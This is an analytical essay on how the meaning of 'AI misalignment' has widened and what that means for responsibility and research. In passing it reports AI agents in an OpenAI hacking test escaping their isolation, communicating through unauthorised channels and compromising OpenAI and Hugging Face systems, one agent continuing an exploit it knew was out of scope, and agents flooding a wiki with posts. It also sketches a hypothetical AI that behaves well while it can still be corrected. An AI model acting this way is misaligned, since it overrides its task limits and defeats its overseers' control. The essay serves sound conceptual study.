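# Conceptual inflation of "AI misalignment" and its effects on responsibility and research agendas

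## What does "misalignment" mean when it is said of an AI system?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want, and misalignment refers to failures of that effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), defines misalignment as a tendency of an AI system to act against human intentions, values or norms. It adds that these intentions and values may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Those groups often want different things, so whether a system counts as misaligned can depend on whose intentions and values are used.

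Some writers now also apply the term "misalignment" to economies, states and other large systems that involve AI, even when each AI does what its operator wants. People disagree about whether this use is a mistake, and following the disagreement requires a few definitions.

### A relation between two things

"Aligned", like "adjacent", describes a relation between things. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) starts from this point. To call x aligned with y is to claim some agreement between them, so anyone who speaks of AI alignment needs to say what is aligned (x) and what target it is aligned with (y).

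An AI system can do perfectly on one target of alignment and badly on another, even when it serves only one person. Suppose someone watching videos late at night tells the system to play the next one. Their clicks also show a preference for more videos, but on reflection they would rather have stopped at eleven, which would also have been better for their interests (sleep, a job in the morning). Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that people's choices display), ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets.

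Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat alignment as a four-way relation among the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. They count technologies that maximise engagement in ways that harm users' well-being as misalignment that has already happened. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that the question "is it aligned?" has no answer until someone specifies for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

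What counts as misalignment depends heavily on the target against which an AI system is judged. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents, systems that edit files and run commands on their own. The study judged agents against what the programmer told them to do and what the programmer meant, and counted a misalignment only where the programmer visibly pushed back. A language model searched the logs and produced 29,896 candidate episodes, of which a second pass removed nearly half. The model had repeatedly flagged agents for departing from its own standard of good conduct when the programmer had shown no dissatisfaction, which meant judging them against the wrong target. Because the study required visible pushback, it left out cases where programmers silently fixed or discarded bad code.

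Much research is less careful about specifying its target. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) collected 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour from a large archive of language-technology research, and annotators labelled the behaviour that each paper aimed for. The most frequent label was "underspecified", though the annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may well name a target in the full text. Common definitions of misalignment are similarly loose. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they all refer to goals or behaviour that people find unintended or undesirable, but behaviour can be one without being the other. For example, a spam generator does what its owner intends, but most people find it undesirable.

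### Three senses in the research literature

Jha and colleagues find three ideals that share the name "alignment", each with its own x and its own y.

In its plainest sense, alignment means task reliability. A system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. This definition compares behaviour that researchers can measure immediately with the developer's intentions. In the logs of Tang and colleagues, for example, an agent was asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but built a page that scrolls forever. This definition counts every mistake as a misalignment, which not everyone accepts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classes a chatbot's accidental falsehoods as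 ordinary reliability failures, separate from deliberate attempts to get round oversight.

Social judiciousness is a different test, under which a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, prolong or worsen undesirable social trends. Here x is the deployed system together with its surroundings, and y is some outside moral standard. A common example is a recommendation feed that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, and thereby encourages addiction or political polarisation. Jha and colleagues would count that feed as reliable at its task but not socially judicious.

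Researchers first used the phrase "AI alignment", around 2016, in the sense of takeover avoidance, which concerns very capable future systems. In this sense, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The example has to be hypothetical, such as a system smarter than its makers that ends up with an aim they did not give it, behaves well while they can still correct it, and pursues the aim once they cannot. Because misalignment here depends on what the system optimises for, good behaviour during testing is rather weak evidence that it is aligned.

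### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

Direct alignment can fail at several points, because an operator has to work out what they want, convey it to the system and then have the system act on it. In one of Korinek and Balwit's cases, the failure is in conveying the goal. Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother, and it calls his boss. In another, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data because he wants to avoid racial bias. The program uses names, addresses and schools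 as proxies for race and still discriminates, which defeats Ted's own goal.

In Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, he learns of this and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system has done what he wanted. In another version, the news dismays him, and Korinek and Balwit treat the case as a failure of direct alignment because he set too narrow a goal. The software and the polarisation are the same in both versions, so the classification depends on what Mark wanted.

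This makes it easy to reclassify a case after the event. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that almost any harm can later pass for "unintended" unless somebody specifies the intention independently of the outcome. The paper proposes judging a system against a target set beforehand, much as negligence law judges conduct by what people could have known at the time.

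Externalities separate direct from social alignment. An externality is a cost or benefit to people who did not agree to it and are neither paid nor charged for it. Polarisation is one example, and Korinek and Balwit also list surveillance, unfair discrimination against loan applicants, and lower wages where AI displaces jobs without creating enough new ones. Externalities can also be good. For example, a tool for scientific discovery may benefit the public far more than its maker. An operator who cared about everyone equally and understood their wishes correctly would weigh all these effects, so direct and social alignment would coincide. Most operators care more about themselves, which is why Korinek and Balwit look to norms, laws and markets to close the gap.

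An externality alone does not make an AI system socially misaligned. Two corporations whose AI systems compete for customers impose heavy losses on each other, yet Korinek and Balwit call such a system socially aligned because society permits the competition. They therefore need an account of what society wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some mild conditions, no mechanism except dictatorship will always turn individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking, so Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial one. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C, but people disagree about B and C. A system that picks B when A is available is socially misaligned, but one that picks B over C when A is not available doesn't violate the ranking, even if those who prefer C strongly object. Many disputes about AI are presumably like the choice between B and C, which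 this test cannot resolve.

### The narrow sense and the wide sense

Social alignment still describes one system at a time. The disputed use of "misalignment" extends beyond single systems, and a fixed pair of terms helps in discussing it.

- In the **narrow sense**, misalignment means that an AI system's aims or behaviour depart from a stated target, such as its developer's or user's intentions.
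- In the **wide sense**, it means that the combined result of many systems, firms and institutions goes against people's interests, even if each system does what its operator intends.

The target in the narrow sense can be broad, provided someone states it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) already called an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. They still applied the term to a single AI, whereas the wide sense applies it to something else.

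A 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a clear case of misalignment in the narrow sense. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, called it a misalignment incident. One of the AI agents described its own behaviour as departing from the target. Großmann quotes it as writing that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing it and that it should continue.

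Großmann illustrates the wide sense with a more ordinary case. People could always submit comments, applications or filings by the hundred, but the labour involved kept the numbers down, and AI removes most of that labour. Suppose a town's planning office can read two hundred objections a month, and thousands of residents each ask an AI assistant to draft one. Each assistant writes an accurate, polite letter, as its user intended. But the office cannot keep up, decisions stall, and the objections with merit wait behind the rest. The arrangement as a whole serves hardly anyone, including the residents. This is an aggregate harm, which many acts cause together and none causes alone.

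*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the word even more broadly, applying "structural misalignment" to conflicts between human entities that result simply from the development of AI. One example, from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, is OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers to label toxic data. In this case, a company and its workers have conflicting goals, whether or not any AI system has done anything.

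### Developers, deployers and regulators

The same actors recur in arguments about responsibility. The developer builds and trains a system, the deployer puts it to use, and the regulator sets and enforces the rules for both. In the planning example, the developer is the AI company that trained the model. If a second firm used that model to run a letter-writing service, that firm would be the deployer and the residents would be its users. The regulator would be whichever authority could limit the service or change how the office accepts objections.

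The roles overlap in practice. Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI as a developer, so the letter-writing firm may be one as well. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, and they acknowledge that these could be separate entities. "It does what its operator wants" therefore leaves unclear whose wants are meant. The AI company may want customers who come back, the letter-writing firm may want volume, and the resident wants to stop a car park. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that every feature a user meets is one that the developer chose and may revise, so alignment work that looks only at the AI's behaviour does not address the developer's choices.

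### What the dispute is about

The worry about the wide sense is really three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

Großmann argues that if a harmful outcome is itself evidence of misalignment, the word risks becoming a catch-all explanation for failure, and nobody can independently test whether a given system was aligned.

A separate claim is that the broad use of "misalignment" shifts blame. Calling an economy misaligned identifies nobody, so the developer, deployer or regulator who could have acted may be overlooked. But critics have said much the same about applying the term to single systems. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which draws on Gebru and Torres, the picture of a "misaligned" AI that endangers human survival helps those who develop and deploy AI to evade accountability. If that is right, the narrow use can shift blame too,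 and it remains to be settled which use shifts it more.

Another claim is that work moves to the wrong discipline, so that engineers try to train away a problem that needs legislation, or legislators wait for engineers to solve it. Großmann fears that waiting for a solution to alignment will delay measures that societies already need. An article in The Conversation, a news site for academic writers, argues that safe AI also depends on political economy and that "alignment" is an inadequate way to think about safety. Both object to relying on technical alignment, and it is an open question whether the wide sense of "misalignment" corrects that reliance or extends it to new problems.

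Defenders of the wide sense object that a definition limited to the model would leave much out. LaCroix, for example, holds that misalignment depends on how objectives, information and conflicts between people interact. In the planning office every assistant passes its test, so an inspector who checked only single systems for misalignment would find none. Bengio and colleagues describe a much larger case, "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control wears away. Their glossary also has an entry for "systemic risks", which arise from the ways AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures. Since harms of this kind already have some names, defenders of the wide sense have to show what the word "misalignment" adds.

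## Has the meaning of "misalignment" widened, and by what measure?

Critics who say that "misalignment" has become inflated are claiming that people once applied the word to fewer things than they do now. Testing this claim requires an account of how concepts widen and a starting point to measure from. Political scientists and psychologists have each developed such an account, and two researchers have applied the psychologists' version to a related word, "safety".

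### Stretching a concept to cover more cases

By 1970 political scientists were comparing countries all over the world, using terms that came from Western politics. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) objected to how they made those terms fit countries elsewhere.

In logic, the extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the concept to apply. A scholar can legitimately enlarge a concept's extension by dropping a property from its intension. For example, "civil service" is useless for describing a society without a formal state, but "administration" covers more societies because it requires fewer properties, and "staff" covers more still. Each step up this "ladder of abstraction" removes a property and leaves the others as precise as before. Conceptual stretching occurs when scholars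 apply a word to new cases without dropping any property, and let the properties become vague instead.

Sartori tests whether a concept has been stretched by asking what it excludes. For example, one school of political science explained politics through "groups" but never said what would not be a group, so nobody could find out whether the concept fitted the world. Sartori thought such words could still serve as chapter headings, but not as tools for collecting facts.

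This standard may be too strict. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, point out that some useful categories have no property that all their members share. They draw on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, that relatives can look alike without all sharing any one feature. In their example, each of six cases lacks a different one of six attributes. A researcher who starts with one case and drops whatever each new case lacks will have no attributes left by the sixth and will discard the category, even though any two of the cases share four attributes.

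Collier and Mahon also describe radial categories, which have a central case with all the typical features and variants with only some of them. In the central case of "mother", a woman supplies half the child's genes, gives birth to it, brings it up and is married to the father. A birth mother or a stepmother fits only part of that description. Speakers avoid stretching such categories by adding an adjective. For example, calling a country with competitive elections but few other democratic institutions an "electoral democracy" makes a more modest claim than calling it a "democracy". The drawback is that people then argue over whether the variants are true members of the category, as they have about democracy.

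### Concept creep

Haslam (2016) argued in *Concept Creep* that many of psychology's concepts for the negative side of human life, including abuse, trauma, addiction and prejudice, had expanded. Concept creep is horizontal when a word spreads to new kinds of case, and vertical when it spreads to milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later spread horizontally to adults at work and to messages online, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

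The theory holds that creep can do good as well as harm. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), Haslam and co-authors say that wider concepts draw attention to neglected suffering, as when negligent parenting came to count as abuse, but may also trivialise severe harm and make people oversensitive to minor harm.

Researchers who examined about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 found that several harm-related words had become more frequent and that some had broadened in meaning. "Addiction", for example, became less associated with substances and more associated with behaviour such as gaming.

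A meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the main American manual of mental disorders found no general loosening of criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had loosened. Yet critics had long complained that each new edition lowered the bar for a diagnosis. Widespread complaints about inflation are therefore fairly weak evidence that it has happened.

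### The case of "safety"

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has crept in both directions since people began to apply it to AI. Their baseline is safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial electronics, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and harm to health has mostly meant death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

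They find two horizontal additions to this baseline. The first is systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. The UK government's AI Safety Institute listed influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among issues relevant to safety. The second is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The vertical addition is harm to everyday wellbeing, such as anxiety or loneliness that chatbots and social media feeds make worse.

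Fearnley and Habli quote two critics of a broad definition of AI safety. John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asked readers to imagine the agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli interpret these remarks as worries that the field will have too much to do and that its central concept will become too vague to use.

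Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress overall. They argue that a wider concept encourages assessors to look at more of the ways AI can hurt people, and pushes developers to say which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But it has also split the field into factions and made it less clear who is responsible for what, and companies may find it easier to present general improvements in a model as safety work. These effects are plausible, but Fearnley and Habli don't measure them, and the gain in clarity is mostly an opportunity they hope people will take.

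The evidence for the creep itself consists of quotations, which show that influential people now use "safety" for these harms, but not how many do so or when they started. Fearnley and Habli are also partly comparing two communities, engineers and people who work on AI, and they acknowledge in a note that they are tracking a change of context as well as a change over time. This matters most for existential risk, because they count a superintelligent AI with goals "misaligned with human values" as a late addition to "safety", although it is the oldest case of "misalignment".

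### Uses of "misalignment" since the mid-2010s

The series starts around 2016 with the takeover sense that Jha and colleagues describe. LaCroix also traces the discussion to theoretical worries about advanced AI, and quotes a description of the concern as "aligning hypothetical future AGI systems to human values" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). In this sense, a future machine might be misaligned with the values of humanity in general. Both accounts describe the early usage in retrospect, though they agree with each other.

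Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 definition, which took human welfare as the target, no longer required the AI to be especially powerful. By 2019 the word was being applied to everyday products. That year, according to *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that social media AI was "already misaligned with humanity", for example because it spreads disinformation. Kierans and colleagues think "humanity" is too broad a target. Russian propagandists who benefit from Facebook's algorithms may well consider themselves aligned with them, and Americans on the right and the left may both call the same system misaligned, some because it suppresses speech and others because it amplifies falsehoods. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the word similarly, to a polarising recommendation model.

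Kierans and colleagues widen the term further by applying it to a population, whose members may be people, AI systems or, in principle, corporations and nation-states. They define misalignment as the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals on some issue. Suppose that 60 members of a population of 100 want one outcome, 40 want another, and the two outcomes are incompatible. Misalignment is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. If everyone wanted the same thing, it would be zero. The calculation doesn't require any member to be an AI, and they say that "alignment" is an appropriate word for what is missing in wars, market competition and unhappy marriages.

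The uses from 2026 go in several directions:

- Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, writes that a system can do what its operator intends and still produce outcomes that are "socially misaligned". Here the outcomes depart from public values such as equality and democracy. The remedy, "sociotechnical alignment", applies to the whole arrangement of software, organisations and laws.
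- Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, use "societal alignment" for a better match between the values that AI systems reproduce and "those of diverse publics".
- LaCroix's "structural" definition keeps an AI system that acts on behalf of human beings, but allows for many of them with conflicting interests. It also counts cases in which the system's objective is correct and people simply cannot check what it is doing.
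- Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, writes that "misaligned culture produces misaligned politics", which in turn produces misaligned regulation. The paper builds on the argument that AI could disempower people gradually, and the target is human flourishing.
- Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, uses "structural misalignment" for the risk that finance, infrastructure, technical capability, productivity and governance develop at different speeds. These are misaligned with one another, as when investment grows faster than the productivity that was meant to repay it.

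Over the decade, the larger change has been in what people call misaligned. At first the term described machines, but by 2026 it could also describe a population, a culture or a sector of the economy. The standard a system was supposed to align with was broad from the start, since early writers already had the values of humanity in mind. Many people now judge a system by its operator's intentions, which is a narrower standard.

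### Which features the uses share

The table breaks the takeover case into three features and checks whether later cases still have them.

| Case | The misaligned thing is an AI system | It departs from its operator's intentions | It goes against people's wider interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent that builds the wrong kind of page | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
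| Feed that polarises users, with its owner's consent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Culture that no longer serves human flourishing | No | No | Yes |
| Investment in AI that outruns productivity | No | No | Not necessarily |

No feature appears in every row. A definition far enough up Sartori's ladder to cover all five cases would keep only the idea that two things fail to match when they should, which is roughly what a mechanic means by misaligned wheels. That definition still excludes things that do match, so it is not as empty as "group" was, but it is not specific to AI.

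Collier and Mahon's approach is more permissive. Takeover can be the central case of a radial category, with the coding agent and the feed as variants that each lack one feature, and the misaligned culture as a more distant variant. Investment that outruns productivity need not have any of the three features, so it is hard to see a family resemblance unless the public also loses out.

Most of the writers from 2026 also add an adjective, such as "structural", "societal" or "sociotechnical", as Collier and Mahon recommend. Readers can then tell that the case is not the central one, but not always what the case is. LaCroix and Herrera, for example, mean different things by "structural".

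### Widened from what?

Fearnley and Habli could defend their baseline on the grounds that safety engineers broadly agree on what "safe" means and have written that meaning into industrial standards. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement, as Jha and colleagues' three ideals show. Whether the meaning of "misalignment" has widened therefore depends on which of at least three available baselines is used.

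If the baseline meaning of "misalignment" is an AI takeover, both of today's main senses are expansions. Applying the word to a coding agent that builds the wrong kind of page is vertical creep, because that failure is much less serious than an AI seizing power. A feed that polarises people while doing what its owner wants is a different kind of failure, so including it is horizontal creep. On this baseline, critics of the wide sense cannot defend the narrow sense as the original meaning, because it also added everyday product failures.

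Several recent writers instead treat alignment with the operator as the original meaning. Wa Nkongolo describes fidelity to the operator's intentions as the traditional understanding of technical alignment. Sarkar and Faik write that the notion of alignment "has expanded from a narrow technical view", which they associate with building in human values and preventing departures from human intentions. On this view, only the societal uses are new. As evidence of the expansion, Sarkar and Faik note that alignment techniques increasingly try to combine the values of many people, and that researchers now also ask how AI systems reorganise the institutions around them. Both developments suggest that the field's interests have broadened, which could happen without a change in the word's meaning.

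A third baseline comes from outside AI. LaCroix compares misalignment with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose interests may differ. The standard examples are shareholders and managers, employers and employees, and citizens and their representatives. If the idea comes from there, it applied to firms and governments before it was extended to machines. This supports the wide sense only partly, because a principal-agent problem needs somebody who delegates and somebody who acts, and an economy or a culture has no obvious principal. LaCroix's own definition also requires a human principal and an AI agent.

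Herrera may not have taken the term "misalignment" from AI alignment research. The framework draws on studies of technological transitions, political economy, research on productivity and labour, and work on responsible governance, and "misalignment" is also an ordinary English word for parts that do not fit together. If so, Herrera can hardly have inflated the technical term, although readers who know it may still confuse the two meanings.

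Takeover seems the best of the three baselines for a claim about the history of the AI term, because it matches the earliest uses that Jha and colleagues and LaCroix describe. Measured against that baseline, the word has widened in both of Haslam's directions. The horizontal widening had begun by 2019, before the current argument about it. People may have good reasons to prefer the narrow sense, but those reasons would have to rest on its usefulness rather than its age.

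### What a count would have to show

Examples can show that a use of "misalignment" exists and roughly when it appeared, but not how common it is. Examples chosen for their breadth will also make the word's meaning look broad. Showing that the term has become inflated in general requires counting how often the broader uses occur.

Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, provide measures that keep different kinds of change apart. They applied them to "mental health" and "mental illness" rather than to "misalignment", but the methods would carry over:

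- **Frequency** is how often the word appears relative to all the other words in the texts. A rise shows that people talk about the subject more, and leaves open whether they mean the same thing by it.
- **Breadth** corresponds to horizontal creep. The researchers sampled up to 50 sentences containing the word from each five-year period and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how far apart the sentences were on average, and repeated the sampling ten times to reduce noise.
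- **Intensity** corresponds to vertical creep. One measure is how emotionally arousing the neighbouring words are. Another is how often an adjective such as "severe" or "extreme" comes before the term, because if writers increasingly need the adjective, the plain word has probably grown weaker.

Each measure could mislead here. The breadth score would rise if researchers began to study misalignment in coding agents, medical chatbots and robots, even if they always used the narrow sense, because the surrounding sentences would differ more. Average usage would also broaden if economists and sociologists started to write about AI and used "misalignment" in their own sense, even if no group had changed what it meant by the word. A count would therefore need to follow the same journals or communities over time.

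It would also need people, or a carefully checked model, to record what the writer calls misaligned, and with what, for each use of the term. Sartori argued more generally that researchers have to form a concept before they can measure it. The many "underspecified" papers in Dönmez and Falenska's collection suggest that this labelling might be difficult.

Even a clear rise in breadth would not show that the concept has become blurred. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) distinguishes a word that gains an additional sense from one that loses precision. "Plane" came to mean an aircraft as well as a flat surface, and hardly anyone confuses the two. "Misalignment" could have gained a societal sense just as harmlessly. To support the critics, researchers would have to show that in a growing share of passages, readers cannot tell what is supposed to be misaligned with what.

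## Does the wide sense still tell one kind of failure from another?

Sartori tested concepts by asking what they exclude. Großmann argues, in effect, that "misalignment" fails this test when people infer it from bad outcomes, because every bad outcome then seems to qualify.

### The catch-all argument

The argument has four premises.

1. People use "misalignment" for harmful results as well as for departures from a specified target.
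2. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After a bad outcome, it is easy to pick a version of the intention that the system violated.
3. Consequences have no natural end date, so a verdict based on them depends on when someone checks.
4. Harm and departure from a target can come apart. A system that meets its target may do harm by accident or through events outside the model, and a system that departs from its target may do none.

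Großmann concludes that harm alone cannot establish that a system was misaligned, so treating it as proof turns the word into a catch-all.

To illustrate the open time horizon, suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2000, 17 years before researchers introduced it. The system did well by what people wanted and knew at the time. If Transformers later contribute to severe harm, someone who judges by consequences alone will have to call the system misaligned, although nothing about it has changed. The verdict could change again if Transformers then prevented a greater harm.

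SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents appear to have been misaligned, and although the damage was presumably small, OpenAI responded by promising a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

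Defenders of the wide sense can accept that harm and departure from a target may occur separately. They want a word that covers precisely the obedient system that does harm. Their definition counts the bad result itself as misalignment, so they do not need to infer misalignment from the result. The vague target and the open time horizon are more serious problems for them, because "people's interests" are at least as easy to reinterpret after the event as "what the operator intended", and also have no end date.

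The narrow sense has the same weakness if nobody writes the intention down. In Korinek and Balwit's example, the category of Mark's feed depended on whether its results dismayed him. So the argument applies to any unstated target, and the wide sense is vulnerable mainly because people often leave its target unstated.

Bad outcomes can still help locate possible misalignment. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, and then to assess separately whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused it. The company does not treat users' mood as a goal.

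The worry about a catch-all is older than the current dispute. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, complained that the alignment problem, as researchers then described it, took in every gap between intention and outcome. By that measure cattle farming is misaligned, because people wanted meat and also got methane. They proposed to draw the line by mechanism:

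- A **strategic** failure occurs when a system changes the world in the course of maximising its reward. In their example, self-driving cars earn reward for driving smoothly, at the legal speed and without accidents. The cars eventually stop, wait for their confused passengers to get out, lock the doors and cruise the motorway empty.
- An **agnostic** failure appears only after training, as a knock-on effect in a complicated world. Netflix's software learned viewers' tastes from data, and binge viewing followed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such effects are not an AI problem.

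This restores a boundary, but it excludes most of what people want the wide sense for.

### Judging before or after the outcome

Großmann compares fixing the target in advance to negligence law, where a driver's conduct is judged by what the driver could have known at the time. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and hits a child who runs out from behind a van is not negligent just because the child was hurt. Racing past a school is careless even if the street happens to be empty. By the same reasoning, the system that invented the Transformer in 2000 was aligned.

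The comparison works for judging choices, but the wide sense describes results. Suppose careful drivers keep colliding at one junction. Perhaps no planner could have foreseen the problem, but the junction is still dangerous and the council should rebuild it. People can fairly conclude this after the collisions, provided they decided beforehand what would count as dangerous, such as more than five injuries a year.

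Another of Großmann's examples shows why it matters whether someone is judging a choice or its result. An AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes potentially dangerous. The choice to help was fine, even though the result may turn out to be bad. A critic who uses the result to condemn the choice is showing hindsight bias.

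### What it costs to fix the target beforehand

A defender of the wide sense can accept all this and state the target first. Korinek and Balwit describe one candidate, "ideal social alignment", which relies on a social welfare function, a formula that turns the welfare of everyone affected into a single score, most simply by adding it up. If someone also names a date and an alternative for comparison, the wide sense becomes exact. An arrangement is misaligned if its score on that date is lower than the alternative's would have been. This standard also covers unforeseen harms, because it specifies the result and not how it comes about. Korinek and Balwit consider the ideal unattainable in practice.

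In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with whatever principles emerge from a fair process. They object that "human intentions" and the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance to a system that deals with many parties, and that neither offers a proper justification to the people the system affects.

Their earlier chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* indicates how this would sort cases. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for example by benefiting the developer while creating an externality for society. Society can also be the favoured party, as when a system unduly limits users' freedom for the sake of national security. The chapter also counts systems as misaligned if they harm users or society and benefit nobody. The classification depends mostly on what "disproportionately"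 means, which the principles are supposed to settle.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested one such process in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five studies with 2,508 people. Some participants chose principles for an AI system from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. They favoured principles that put the worst-off first more often than participants who knew their position, and more often endorsed such principles on reflection. People choose a principle in this way before the outcome occurs, so nobody can tailor it to the outcome.

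Großmann finds Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but argues that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the obvious candidate, democratic decision-making. Supporters can defend it by appealing to its good results or to its legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that both defences are harder to make than people commonly assume, and recommend combining public input with expert judgment and institutional safeguards.

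*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests a more familiar model. People generally accept contested decisions by public health officials and car designers because these professionals answer indirectly to democratic institutions and can give reasons that others can challenge. On this model, a target could be legitimate even if many people would have chosen a different one.

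Someone also has to interpret the principles. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the comparisons that people label to train AI systems. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares labellers to judges and argues that current methods leave them excessive discretion, which nobody scrutinises. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. After a disaster, an investigator would have much the same freedom to interpret the principles so that the system had violated them, and hindsight would again influence the judgement. Written rulings on earlier cases would reduce that freedom, as precedents do in court, although they take time to accumulate.

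It is also unclear whose conduct the principles should describe. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) builds on studies showing that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently. Principles based on how a person should act could therefore differ from those based on what people expect of a machine.

Finally, targets go out of date. Großmann points out that AI systems may change the preferences and values that people later use to judge them. If a society updates its target, it has to judge earlier choices by the earlier target.

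These drawbacks are considerable, but the narrow sense has most of them too whenever its target is broader than a plain instruction. By accepting them, defenders get a wide sense that someone could apply wrongly and be corrected. Cases make it easier to see whether it also helps anyone choose a remedy.

### A disobedient agent and an obedient feed

In the cases that follow, "externality" and "defect" are alternatives to "misalignment". A product has a defect if it departs from its own design or if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

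The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a case of plain disobedience. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

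The narrow sense works well here. The target existed beforehand, and the verdict would be the same if the models had done no damage. The narrow sense also suggests retraining the models and containing them better. The wide sense adds little, because the trouble did not come from a combination of obedient systems. "Externality" identifies Hugging Face as an outsider that was harmed, and suggests that OpenAI should compensate it. But the term would apply equally if OpenAI had ordered the break-in and the models had obeyed. "Defect" covers the leaky test environment as well as the models, and suggests repairing both.

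The polarising feed is aligned in the narrow sense because it maximises clicks, as its owner asked. Calling it misaligned in the wide sense requires someone to have said beforehand that polarisation counts as a failure and how to measure it. The natural remedy is to change what the system maximises, which requires either a willing owner or a rule that forces the change.

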